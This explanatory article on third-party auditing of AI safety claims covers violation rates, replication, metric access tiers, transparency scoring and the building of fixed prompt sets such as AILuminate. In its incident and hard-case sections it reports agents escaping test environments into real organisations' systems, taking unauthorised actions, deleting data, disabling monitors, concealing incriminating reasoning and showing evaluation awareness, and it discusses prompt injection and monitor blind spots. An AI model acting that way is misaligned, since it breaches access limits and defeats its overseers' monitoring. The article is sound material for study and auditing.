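# Third-party auditing of AI safety claims: fixed prompt sets, repeated evaluations and tiered reporting

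## Why outsiders check AI safety claims, and the terms they use

Third-party auditing of AI safety claims means that someone outside an AI company checks whether the company's published claims about the safety of its models are true. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google usually releases a new model with a system card, a report that includes results from the company's own safety tests. Customers, insurers and governments use those results to decide how far to trust the model. Few of them could produce the results themselves, and system cards can give little detail about how the company got them, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* in September 2026.

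The company that wants to release a model quickly also decides whether it is too dangerous to release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe this as a structural conflict of interest, and point to pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early. They add that even an honest team can miss what an outsider would notice, because people who work closely together tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Someone who reads only the published material cannot tell whether the company made a mistake, softened a bad result or left it out.

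### What a 1% failure rate depends on

Suppose a company tests its new model on 2,000 prompts, gets 20 harmful answers, and announces that the model gave harmful answers to 1% of its test prompts. (All the figures in this example are invented.) What would an outsider need to know before believing the claim?

An AI model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text and other data to respond to a user's input, called the prompt. Most people use a model only through a deployed system, a product such as ChatGPT, in which the company has connected the model to a chat window, given it standing instructions and perhaps tools such as web search, and added safeguards (filters, monitors and blocks meant to stop harmful use). These safeguards can make the product's failure rate lower than the model's. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 20 of 2,000 prompts, or 1%. If the filters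 would have caught 15 of those answers, the product fails on 5 prompts, or 0.25%. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be wrong by a factor of four.

Real tests differ in whether they include a model's safeguards. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside specialists in biology and cybersecurity testing models with and without safety mitigations, because the company wanted to know what the underlying model could do. The models in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had been through safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that the company uses with its released models. Anthropic wrote that those safeguards would have blocked the harmful behaviour it found. That claim is about the whole system, so an outsider would have to test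 the model with the safeguards in place to confirm it.

In the simplest kind of evaluation, researchers give a model or system a series of questions or scenarios and analyze the responses. The questions make up the prompt set, and the 1% failure rate means little without knowing what that set contains. If half of the 2,000 prompts are innocent requests that no model would answer harmfully, the failure rate on the other 1,000 is 2%. If all the dangerous requests are blunt, the model may refuse every one of them and still comply when a user presents the same request as a scene from a novel. The failure rate in real conversations may also differ from the test result. Testers choose prompts to provoke failures, so the everyday rate may be far lower, although it could be higher for a kind of harm that the testers never thought of.

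A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, also has to decide which answers were harmful, and it needs a rule for doing so. An answer that opens with a refusal and then supplies half the recipe counts as a failure under some rules but not others. The violation rate is the share of prompts on which the answer breaks the stated rule, and the company's 1% is a violation rate. If the grader never flags a harmless answer but misses one harmful answer in three, there were really 30 failures, not just the 20 it found, and the true rate is 1.5%.

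The harness is the software around the model during the test. It sends the prompts, adds instructions, supplies any tools or memory, and controls how many attempts the model gets. Suppose an outsider's harness tries each prompt ten times and counts a failure if any answer is harmful. If the model fails only on the same 1% of prompts, and does so every time, the share of failing prompts stays at 1%. But if every prompt has an independent 1% chance of failure at each attempt, the share rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. In that case, a team that tries each prompt once and a team that tries it ten times could correctly report figures almost ten times apart for the same model and prompts.

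For this reason the outsider needs the evaluation protocol, the full written procedure for the test. It specifies the model version, settings, prompts, tools, scoring and exclusions. Exclusions are easy to overlook. If the company dropped 100 prompts on which its software crashed, and most of those prompts were long and difficult, the violation rate fell even though the model was no safer. Without a protocol, an outsider who gets a violation rate of 3% where the company got 1% cannot tell whether the company made an error or the two ran different tests.

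### Evaluation, verification and audit

An outsider who doubts the 1% can check it in quite different ways, and public discussion tends to call all of them "auditing". Brundage and colleagues offer more exact terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming whether one specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. They call all of this work "assessment".

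In the example, an outsider who writes new prompts and tests the model on them is doing an evaluation. One who reruns the company's protocol on the same model version to see whether the result is again 1% is doing verification. An auditor would also examine the company itself, checking whether it tested the version it released, whether anyone discarded an earlier, worse result, and whether the people who approved the release followed the company's safety policy.

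An auditor can repeat a company's test, run a new one, or check whether the company followed its own policy, and the results can differ. Repeating the test might give 1% again while a fresh set of prompts gives 12%, which would mean that the company reported its result accurately but the test was weak. Or both tests might come out well, and the auditor might still find that company policy forbade release above 0.5%. A headline that a model has "passed an outside audit" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these checks the auditor did.

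Anyone with a customer account can run a fresh test on a released product, but an audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, requires deep access to non-public information. They grade audits into four assurance levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. An audit also requires a standard to audit against, and the field is weak in this respect. Brundage and colleagues say their scheme depends on meaningful standards, and evaluators told NPR that no standards govern how they work with the companies or what their reports must contain.

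A new test by an independent team can have the same weaknesses as a company's own. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative much beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) adds sources of variation. These are reasons for distrusting any single result, whoever produced it, but not for leaving the testing to the company. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, still counted evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models.

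### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced ("frontier") models, sorts outside assessments into three categories by purpose.

In confirmation, outsiders work within the developer's framework and check its assessment for accuracy, completeness and good reasoning. To check robustness, they test whether the safety conclusion still holds under a different method of their choosing. This may be an open-ended study with their own tests, or an adversarial one in which testers try to break the safeguards as an attacker would. In supplementation, the developer brings in specialists, in biosecurity for example, to design a test that its own staff could not design. This may well make a model safer, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the 1% figure, since nobody has checked it.

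Fixed prompts and repeated protocols are mainly used to confirm results. The Forum calls this replication testing, which means rerunning key evaluations to see whether they give the same results. Assessors sometimes rerun a whole suite with identical prompts and scoring, but more often they choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. If the company in the example had promised not to release any model with a violation rate above 1.2%, its 1% rate would be an obvious candidate. According to the Forum, replication in practice reveals errors in how the developer carried out its procedure, biases in scoring, and models whose behaviour shifts with small changes in wording or temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into each answer.

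A fixed prompt set can also partly test robustness if outsiders wrote it, because the company then had no say in the choice of prompts. But it can't reproduce the way a person trying to break a safeguard reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt.

The Forum says that replication has practical limits. The assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, and these are often hard to get. Computing time costs money. Models do not always give the same answer twice, so some variation will remain even when both teams do everything right.

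Rerunning a test cannot show that it measured the right thing. Questions about pathogens may measure the ability to build a biological weapon or just general knowledge of microbiology, and a rerun will produce the same score either way. Somebody has to examine the test's design to find out which, a process the Forum calls methodology review and also classes as confirmation. Sometimes review is the only practical option. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the major labs have the infrastructure to repeat this experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results instead. It changed its procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

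The Forum's members are the companies being assessed, and its account reflects their position. The Forum says developers may use outside assessment "where appropriate", and it leaves broader auditing out of its scope. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. The two groups disagree partly about where the danger lies. If a model that the company never releases can cause harm, even careful checks of the figures in system cards will not cover that danger.

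### Who does the checking

Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Much of the best-known work comes from nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own, and SecureBio tests what they can do in biology. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate.

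Commercial firms also do this work. Irregular builds and helps run cybersecurity tests for Anthropic. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Many of these evaluators, nonprofit or commercial, depend on the developers for access, and some for money, which has led to disputes over their independence.

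Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. The UK institute also publishes unwelcome findings. In August 2026 it disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests, and that one agent had created fake online identities (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OpenAI, Anthropic AI Agents Implicated in New Security Breaches*, 2026).

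### Why the matter became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had every reason to search thoroughly, but its first review missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed in September, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026).

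Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). In the United States, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House on 29 September that includes a commitment to independent external auditors or evaluators. In December they agreed to hire those auditors by the end of the year but set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The accord also does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

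## Sorting safety metrics by the access needed to check them

An outsider with an ordinary customer account can measure how often an AI product gives harmful answers to a fixed set of prompts, refuses harmless requests, gets facts wrong or tells users what they want to hear. They can also track these rates from one version to the next. But outsiders need access to the company's records to check its figures for real-world failures, incidents, repair times, account bans or the monitoring of agents. Some results should not go to the general public because they would help an attacker, such as the exact settings of a filter or a weakness the company has yet to fix.

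### Two questions to ask of any metric

A safety metric's category depends on whether an outsider can generate both its numerator and its denominator alone, and on whether publishing the figure or its breakdown would help an attacker or expose users.

Most safety metrics are fractions, and an outsider may be able to produce only the numerator or only the denominator. For wrongful refusals, a tester can get both by sending a product 500 harmless requests and counting the refusals. But if a journalist collects 40 screenshots of a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, nobody outside the company knows how many conversations took place or how many other failures went unnoticed. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose and found that none gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Outsiders can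 make rough estimates of prevalence from public data, but they cannot calculate it.

The second question covers the breakdown separately because publishing it can do harm, even though the total is often harmless. A company that says its filter stops 95% of requests for help with weapons tells an attacker very little. If it adds that the filter stops 99% of such requests in English and 60% in Swahili (both figures are invented), attackers know to use Swahili. Breakdowns can also expose users. If a report lists two self-harm conversations in one small town in one month, neighbours may be able to guess who was involved.

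When the two answers conflict, the second should take precedence. Anyone with a home computer may find a way past a product's safeguards, but publishing it while it still works puts other people at risk. OpenAI's rules require outside researchers to keep a reported flaw confidential until the company authorises disclosure, according to the *OpenAI Transparency Report*, an item-by-item scoring by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models.

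The table applies both questions to 13 metrics.

| Metric | Definition | Who can check it | What could be published | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measurable through the public product* | | | | |
| Violation rate on fixed prompts | Share of the agreed prompts that draw a rule-breaking answer | Anyone with an account and a grader | The rate, the protocol and the public part of the prompt set | Readers take it for the failure rate in everyday use |
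| Wrongful refusal rate | Share of harmless requests that the product refuses | Anyone with an account | The rate by topic, with the prompts | A product that refuses nothing, however harmful, scores perfectly |
| Factual error rate | Share of answers with at least one false claim | Anyone who can establish the right answers | The rate by subject, and how often the model declines to answer | It depends heavily on how hard the questions are |
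| Sycophancy rate | Share of answers that endorse a user's mistaken view | Anyone with an account | The rate, with the prompts | Short tests can miss flattery that builds up over a long conversation |
| Change between versions | Difference in any rate above when the same test runs on an old and a new version | Anyone who tested the old version while it was available | Both rates, with dates and version names | A change of grader can look like a change in the model |
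| *Published by the company, checked against its records* | | | | |
| Prevalence | Share of real conversations or tasks in which a given failure occurs | An auditor with a sample of production traffic | The rate, its margin of error and the sampling method | Failures that the detector misses make the product look safer |
| Incident count | Number of events that meet the company's definition of an incident | An auditor with the logs | The count by severity, with the definition | It falls when detection gets worse |
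| Time to fix | Time from the company learning of a failure to a working fix | An auditor with the repair records, or outsiders for flaws they reported | The median and the slowest cases | It leaves out failures that are still open |
| Account bans | Number of accounts closed for breaking the rules | An auditor with the enforcement records | The count by reason, with appeals and their results | It mixes dangerous use with minor breaches |
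| Share of agent activity monitored | Share of agents' actions that a monitor examines | An auditor with the system logs | The share, and which activity falls outside it | A monitor can examine everything and notice little |
| *Too sensitive for general release* | | | | |
| Filter thresholds | The score at which a filter blocks a request or answer | An auditor with internal access | The date of the last change, and whether it made the filter stricter | A strict threshold on a poor filter gives little protection |
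| Detailed biological or cyber results | Which dangerous tasks the model completed, and how | Specialist or government evaluators | The overall conclusion, and whether the model crossed a danger threshold | A summary can hide how hard the testers tried |
| Unpatched weaknesses | Known ways past the safeguards that still work | An auditor bound to secrecy | The number and age of open cases, with details after the fix | A low number may mean that few people looked |

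### What a customer account is enough to measure

Some of OpenAI's older tests take little access to check, because anybody can send the same prompts to a product. For the *o1 System Card* (2024), OpenAI drew some of its test prompts from public collections. From WildChat, a set of a million ChatGPT conversations, it took the 200 that its moderation software scored highest in each category of harmful content. It also used XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). An automatic grader checked whether the model avoided unsafe answers to the WildChat prompts and helped with the XSTest questions. The two results should be read together, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect safety score without helping anyone.

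Testing for sycophancy takes a little more design. A tester can ask each factual question twice, once with the user leaning towards the right answer and once towards a wrong one, and count how often the model's answer follows the user's. This needs no company records, and even a competitor can do it. In 2025 Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy and cooperation with misuse, among other things, and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities.

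However, measuring the same quantity as a company is easier than checking the number the company reported. Wan and colleagues call a test externally reproducible only if the developer publishes the code and prompts. By that standard, only IBM among the 13 companies had a reproducible risk evaluation, and no company had a reproducible evaluation of its safeguards against those risks.

Harder tests may have made this worse. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI said that recent models did almost perfectly on its standard set of harmful requests, so the set no longer revealed small changes in safety. It planned to replace the set with "Production Benchmarks", harder conversations modelled on real use. That is a good reason to change the test, but outsiders can't download a company's production data, so its most informative violation rate may now be one of the hardest to repeat.

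Results from these harder tests are also easy to misread. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model it released that September, OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", because it built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. It also ran them without the product's safeguards. The factual error test is similarly skewed, since it uses conversations in which users had flagged a mistake. These figures can support a claim that Astra makes fewer errors than its predecessor on difficult cases, but they are poor evidence of how often a customer will meet an error.

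Outsiders may have an advantage in comparing model versions. OpenAI cautions readers against comparing scores across its system cards, because its policies, graders and test data change over time. Nineteen days after publishing Astra's scores on HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, it also corrected them because it had run the test with the wrong configuration. An outsider who keeps the prompts, settings and grader fixed can make a cleaner comparison, as long as the old version is still available or the outsider tested it before it was withdrawn.

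A product can also change without a new model. Developers steer a model with a system prompt, standing instructions that take priority over what the user writes. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, recall that an unauthorised edit to the system prompt led Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to make false claims of a "white genocide". They argue that published system prompts are evidence of what a developer intends, but only tests of the outputs can establish how the system behaves. They want testers to look for both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals, and to repeat the tests after every update.

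Even a tester who needs nothing from the company can be blocked, because hundreds of harmful prompts from one account look like abuse and the company may close the account. Some developers offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith. Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI credit for such a promise but noted that it was unclear whether this covered problems with the model's behaviour as well as ordinary security flaws. A tester would be wise to get written permission first.

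### What companies publish now

In May 2025, OpenAI opened its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page of test scores for its models. The hub covered harmful content, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), obedience to instructions and attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), according to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*. OpenAI's current page, *Deployment safety*, collects its system cards and their updates, and links to separate reports on content moderation, child safety and requests for user data.

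The system cards consist mostly of test results, but some statements concern live operation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a short companion to the Astra card, says that the company monitors all external use of Astra in which the model operates tools, looking for misaligned behaviour (actions that go against what its users or developers want). This amounts to a claim of 100% coverage, which customers cannot verify because monitored and unmonitored sessions may look the same to them.

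Anthropic also publishes counts of the accounts it bans. The first report in the series, *Platform Security* (2025), lists 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) lists 690,000 for the first half of 2025. The January 2026 edition of that report lists 1.45 million for the second half of 2025, and the July 2026 edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

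The figures don't show whether dangerous use grew almost eightfold in six months. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* explains that the company also bans accounts for breaching its terms of service and for signing up from an unsupported location. A campaign against sign-ups from one country could therefore produce millions of bans with no change in harmful requests. The stated grounds for bans have also widened. Both 2025 pages mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the 2026 editions add the terms of service and the policy on supported regions.

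Banned users filed 52,000 appeals in the second half of 2025 and 398,000 in the first half of 2026, about 3.5 per 100 bans in both periods. But the number of bans Anthropic reversed rose from 1,700 to 42,000, or from about 3% of appeals to almost 11%. The company may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. An auditor could find out by rereading a random sample of cases.

An outsider can check units and arithmetic without access to the records. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content that it had reported to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for child abuse cases. For the following six months, it counted reports instead, and gave a total of 15,079. One report may contain several pieces of content, so the apparent tripling does not show a trend. Anthropic also divided the second total into three categories,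 which add up to 14,825, or 254 fewer than the total. There may be an innocent reason for the difference, but any careful reader could ask the company about it.

The law now requires some of this reporting. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) follows templates that European rules prescribe for content moderation, although it covers only certain features of Anthropic's chatbot. Shared templates at least make it harder to change a definition between reporting periods.

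### What the transparency index measures

The most systematic comparison of company disclosure is the index Wan and colleagues published in December 2025. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator and settled disagreements by discussion, and the companies could then respond. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before.

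Part of that fall may come from changes to the index itself. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators and set stricter standards for others. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. For companies that did not submit one, the researchers searched for public information themselves and may have missed some. Still, some companies had stopped disclosing information that they had published in earlier years, which the change of indicators does not explain.

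The companies scored low on most of what happens after release. The table shows the share of indicators that Wan and colleagues awarded to six of the 13 companies, and the average for all 13.

| Topic | Average of 13 | IBM | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring after release | 43% | 100% | 71% | 57% | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| Impact | 29% | 86% | 14% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 0% |
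| Usage data | 25% | 80% | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stanford CRFM gave OpenAI 71% for monitoring, or five points out of seven, based on o3, the company's main model in spring 2025. The points were for its bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws), its rules for disclosing flaws, its safe harbour, its procedure for security incidents and its cooperation with government testers. OpenAI received no points for reporting misuse incidents or summarising user feedback, nor, under other headings, for reporting the amount of usage or statistics on enforcing its rules. A company can therefore score 71% for monitoring without publishing any figures on how often its product fails.

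For example, OpenAI's scheme earned the bug bounty point even though it excluded jailbreaks and hallucinations. On some indicators, a company earns the point by stating that it has no policy. This is reasonable for an index of transparency, since admitting to having no policy is informative, but it makes a high score weak evidence of safety. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue for keeping a model's capability, its behaviour under test and its developer's disclosures separate instead of merging them into one safety score. The index is most useful to an auditor for showing which denominators are missing from companies' disclosures.

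### Hard case: how much a filter misses

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful material it lets through. An outsider could seemingly measure it by sending 1,000 harmful requests and counting the harmful answers.

Suppose an outsider sends a product 1,000 harmful requests and 10 get harmful answers (these figures are invented). The product fails on 1% of requests, but the filter's miss rate may be much higher. If the model refused 950 of the requests itself and drafted harmful answers to the other 50, the filter caught 40 of those drafts and missed 10, a miss rate of 20%. A refusal by the model and a block by the filter may look the same from outside, so the outsider can count the 10 misses but not the 50 harmful drafts needed to calculate that rate.

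The company can separate the two in a test, but doing so in real use is harder. Its logs show only what the filter caught, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations that passed to find what it missed. Suppose the filter correctly flags 900 conversations in a million, and reviewers find one harmful case among 10,000 of the rest. This suggests about 100 missed cases and a miss rate of 10%. But with only one case found, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.3% to 38%. Publishing the 10% figure without the sample size would hide that uncertainty.

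Publishing an overall rate helps attackers a little, because it suggests how many attempts they will need, but they can learn that by trying. Publishing a breakdown by topic, language or style of attack would do much more harm. It is therefore sensible for the company to publish one overall rate with its margin of error and show the breakdown only to an auditor. Outsiders can measure how often the whole product fails, which matters more to its users.

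OpenAI has already published a figure of roughly this kind. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 prompt injections on a version of Astra with its safeguards switched on. A prompt injection hides instructions in material such as a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. OpenAI reports an estimated success rate of 8.5% when the attacker gets 15 attempts at each scenario, compared with 27.0% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

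### Hard case: a fall in reported incidents

A company that reports fewer incidents than last year may have a safer product, fewer users or a worse detector. Anthropic's count of banned accounts fell by 37% between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, and nobody could tell why from the published number.

In a subtler example from the Astra system card, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to its coding agent, Codex, and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol produce the next step in each. A monitor then flagged misaligned behaviour and graded its severity. Sol received 73 flags at the second-highest level, for acts such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Astra received 34, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Neither model received any flags at the highest level.

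But the monitor's flags depended partly on each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Elsewhere in the same card, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect missing evidence rather than better behavior. OpenAI did check whether evaluation awareness explained the fall. Signs of it appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This check cannot correct for awareness that was absent from the written reasoning.

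The improvement is easier to believe for some kinds of behaviour than for others. OpenAI says that a monitor could detect many highly destructive acts without reading the model's reasoning, and deleting a database is probably one of them. Such a monitor would not detect deliberately poor work on a safety experiment, because without the reasoning it looks like an honest mistake.

A company could make a falling incident count more convincing by testing its monitor with planted incidents. Suppose it reports 80 real incidents in one quarter, and its monitor catches 80 of 100 planted ones. That suggests about 100 real incidents occurred. The next quarter it reports 60, but the monitor catches only 50 of 100 planted ones, which suggests the real total rose to about 120 even though the reported count fell. The estimate works only if the planted incidents are about as hard to spot as the real ones,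 and a company can plant only failures it has already thought of. It could safely publish the monitor's overall catch rate beside the incident count, but a list of the planted incidents the monitor missed would show an attacker, or a model later trained on the list, what the monitor fails to notice.

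## Building and keeping a fixed set of test prompts

A set of test prompts, like a list of planted incidents, loses its value once a model has trained on it. The company can then report a better score without having made the model any safer. Whoever builds a prompt set therefore has to control who sees it, as well as ensure that it measures the right thing.

AILuminate is the best-documented canonical prompt set for safety, meaning an agreed and versioned set that every party runs. It comes from MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops benchmarks (standard tests) for AI. In *AILUMINATE*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain how they built the first version. Official guidance is more limited. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators on choosing and running existing tests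 but doesn't cover building new ones. It is backed by ten governments and the bodies that test AI for them.

### From a rule to a set of prompts

The builders first have to define what counts as a violation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and to list what they leave out. Under AILuminate's rule on medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, an answer passes if it carries a disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. A chatbot that recommends the wrong dose and adds "consult a doctor" could pass, so a good grade doesn't show that its medical advice is sound.

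The next step is to list hazards and kinds of user. AILuminate covers 12 hazards, including violent crimes, self-harm, privacy and defamation. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a narrower index, limited to harms that almost everyone condemns. It omits bias and manipulation because the correct response on those topics is a matter of judgment. A narrow list causes fewer arguments, but it can't support claims about the hazards it omits.

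AILuminate's prompts represent two kinds of user. One asks for something harmful outright, and the other knows a little about AI safety and offers an excuse, such as being a safety researcher. The ordinary grade therefore reflects how a system handles unskilled users, not expert attackers who adapt to each refusal. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to refine its attacks, raising their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate, but that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

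AILuminate's official test has about 500 prompts for each of the 24 combinations of hazard and user type (12 hazards, two user types). Three suppliers wrote roughly equal shares of the prompts, which limits the influence of any one firm's habits. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total, across four languages.

The number of combinations grows with each added language, and ten languages would give 240. An outside auditor who could run 2,400 prompts would have ten for each combination. If none of those ten drew a harmful answer, the true failure rate for that combination could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 500 prompts and no failures, the limit would be 0.6%. A small team will learn more by testing a few combinations with many prompts each.

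Leaving out languages also has drawbacks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Translating an English set is the cheap solution, and MLCommons let its suppliers combine machine translation with human revision. But because its main suppliers had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture, MLCommons also had an Indian organisation, Tattle Civic Tech, write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes with the help of social workers, psychologists and journalists.

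Crowdsourcing is another way to get prompts from native speakers. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a contest in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make AI models misbehave, 4,216 of which passed validation. Swahili accounts for a third of these and Akan for 3.2%, or about 135 tests. That is enough to find a model's weaknesses in Akan, but a 5% failure rate would have a margin of error of nearly four percentage points. A builder who wants to compare languages should set the number of prompts for each language before collecting them.

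### Harmless look-alikes and expected answers

A prompt set also needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as XSTest's question about killing a Python process, to detect models that refuse too much. AILuminate doesn't include such prompts. MLCommons acknowledges in *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* that a system could avoid all hazardous output while producing nothing useful, but it considers such a system an outlier.

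This may be a problem for safety benchmarks in general. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight benchmarks. They found that three factors explained most of the differences between models, and one was how strictly a model refuses.

Artificial Analysis tests harmful and harmless requests of the same type and combines the two results into one score, giving more weight to refusals. Publishing both rates as well is better because a combined score can hide a large difference. In an invented example, an index counts refusals twice as heavily as helpful answers. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones would score 86. A model that refuses 84% and answers 90% would also score 86, even though it complies with harmful requests 16 times as often.

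People then label each prompt with the response they expect, such as a refusal, a full answer or an answer with a warning. Several people should do this independently, because their disagreements show where the rule is unclear. People also need to label a sample of real answers to check the automatic grader, whose errors can distort the result. For AILuminate, three raters judged each sampled answer and the majority decided. In its newer plans, MLCommons (2026) wants qualified people to review the ambiguous cases that an automatic grader handles badly. It argues that benchmarks often drop these cases or score them unreliably, although they may test the most important boundaries.

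Some subjects need expert labels. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with the US government's AI testing centre, recently renamed CAISSI, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions. Models often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they had identified the danger. Labelling each question only "refuse" or "answer" would miss much of this.

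### Splitting the set and freezing a version

The builder divides the prompts at random into a public part and a held-back part. The split has to be random because comparing the two parts later is valid only if they are equally hard. MLCommons drew its practice and official sets from the same pool, with 12,000 prompts in each set. It published 10% of the practice set, offers the rest on request and keeps the official set confidential.

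| AILuminate test | Prompts | Grader | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 public prompts | Open model | Internal only |
| Offline practice | Full practice set | Open model | Internal only |
| Online practice | About half of the full benchmark set, chosen at random | MLCommons' private grader | Internal only |
| Official | 12,000 hidden prompts | MLCommons' private grader | Public, once MLCommons has published it |

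The grader is kept secret for a different reason from the prompts. A developer with a copy could use it as a filter in its own product, block every answer the grader would mark down, and get a perfect score while the product still gives harmful answers that the grader misses.

Once the set is final, the builder gives it a version number and stops changing it. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the held-back prompts is also worthwhile. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. Outsiders can't work out the prompts from the hash, but if the builder later releases them, anyone can check that they haven't changed since the hash was published.

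According to MLCommons, version 1.1 of its AILuminate safety benchmark covers English and French, with over 24,000 prompts per language. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, also from MLCommons, lists Chinese as well. The AILuminate family, which includes separate jailbreak tests, has 59,624 prompts, and MLCommons has run it on 109 models. In mid-2026, MLCommons still labeled the jailbreak benchmark a draft, version 0.5.

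AILuminate grades a system mostly by dividing its violation rate by a reference rate. The reference rate is the higher of the rates for the two safest small open models MLCommons has tested. If it is 2%, a system gets "Very Good" at up to 1%, "Good" between 1% and 3%, "Fair" from 3% to just under 6%, and "Poor" at 6% or more. Only "Excellent" has a fixed limit, 0.1%. As small open models become safer, a system that has not changed can drop from "Good" to "Fair" in a later version, so following a trend requires the violation rates behind the grades.

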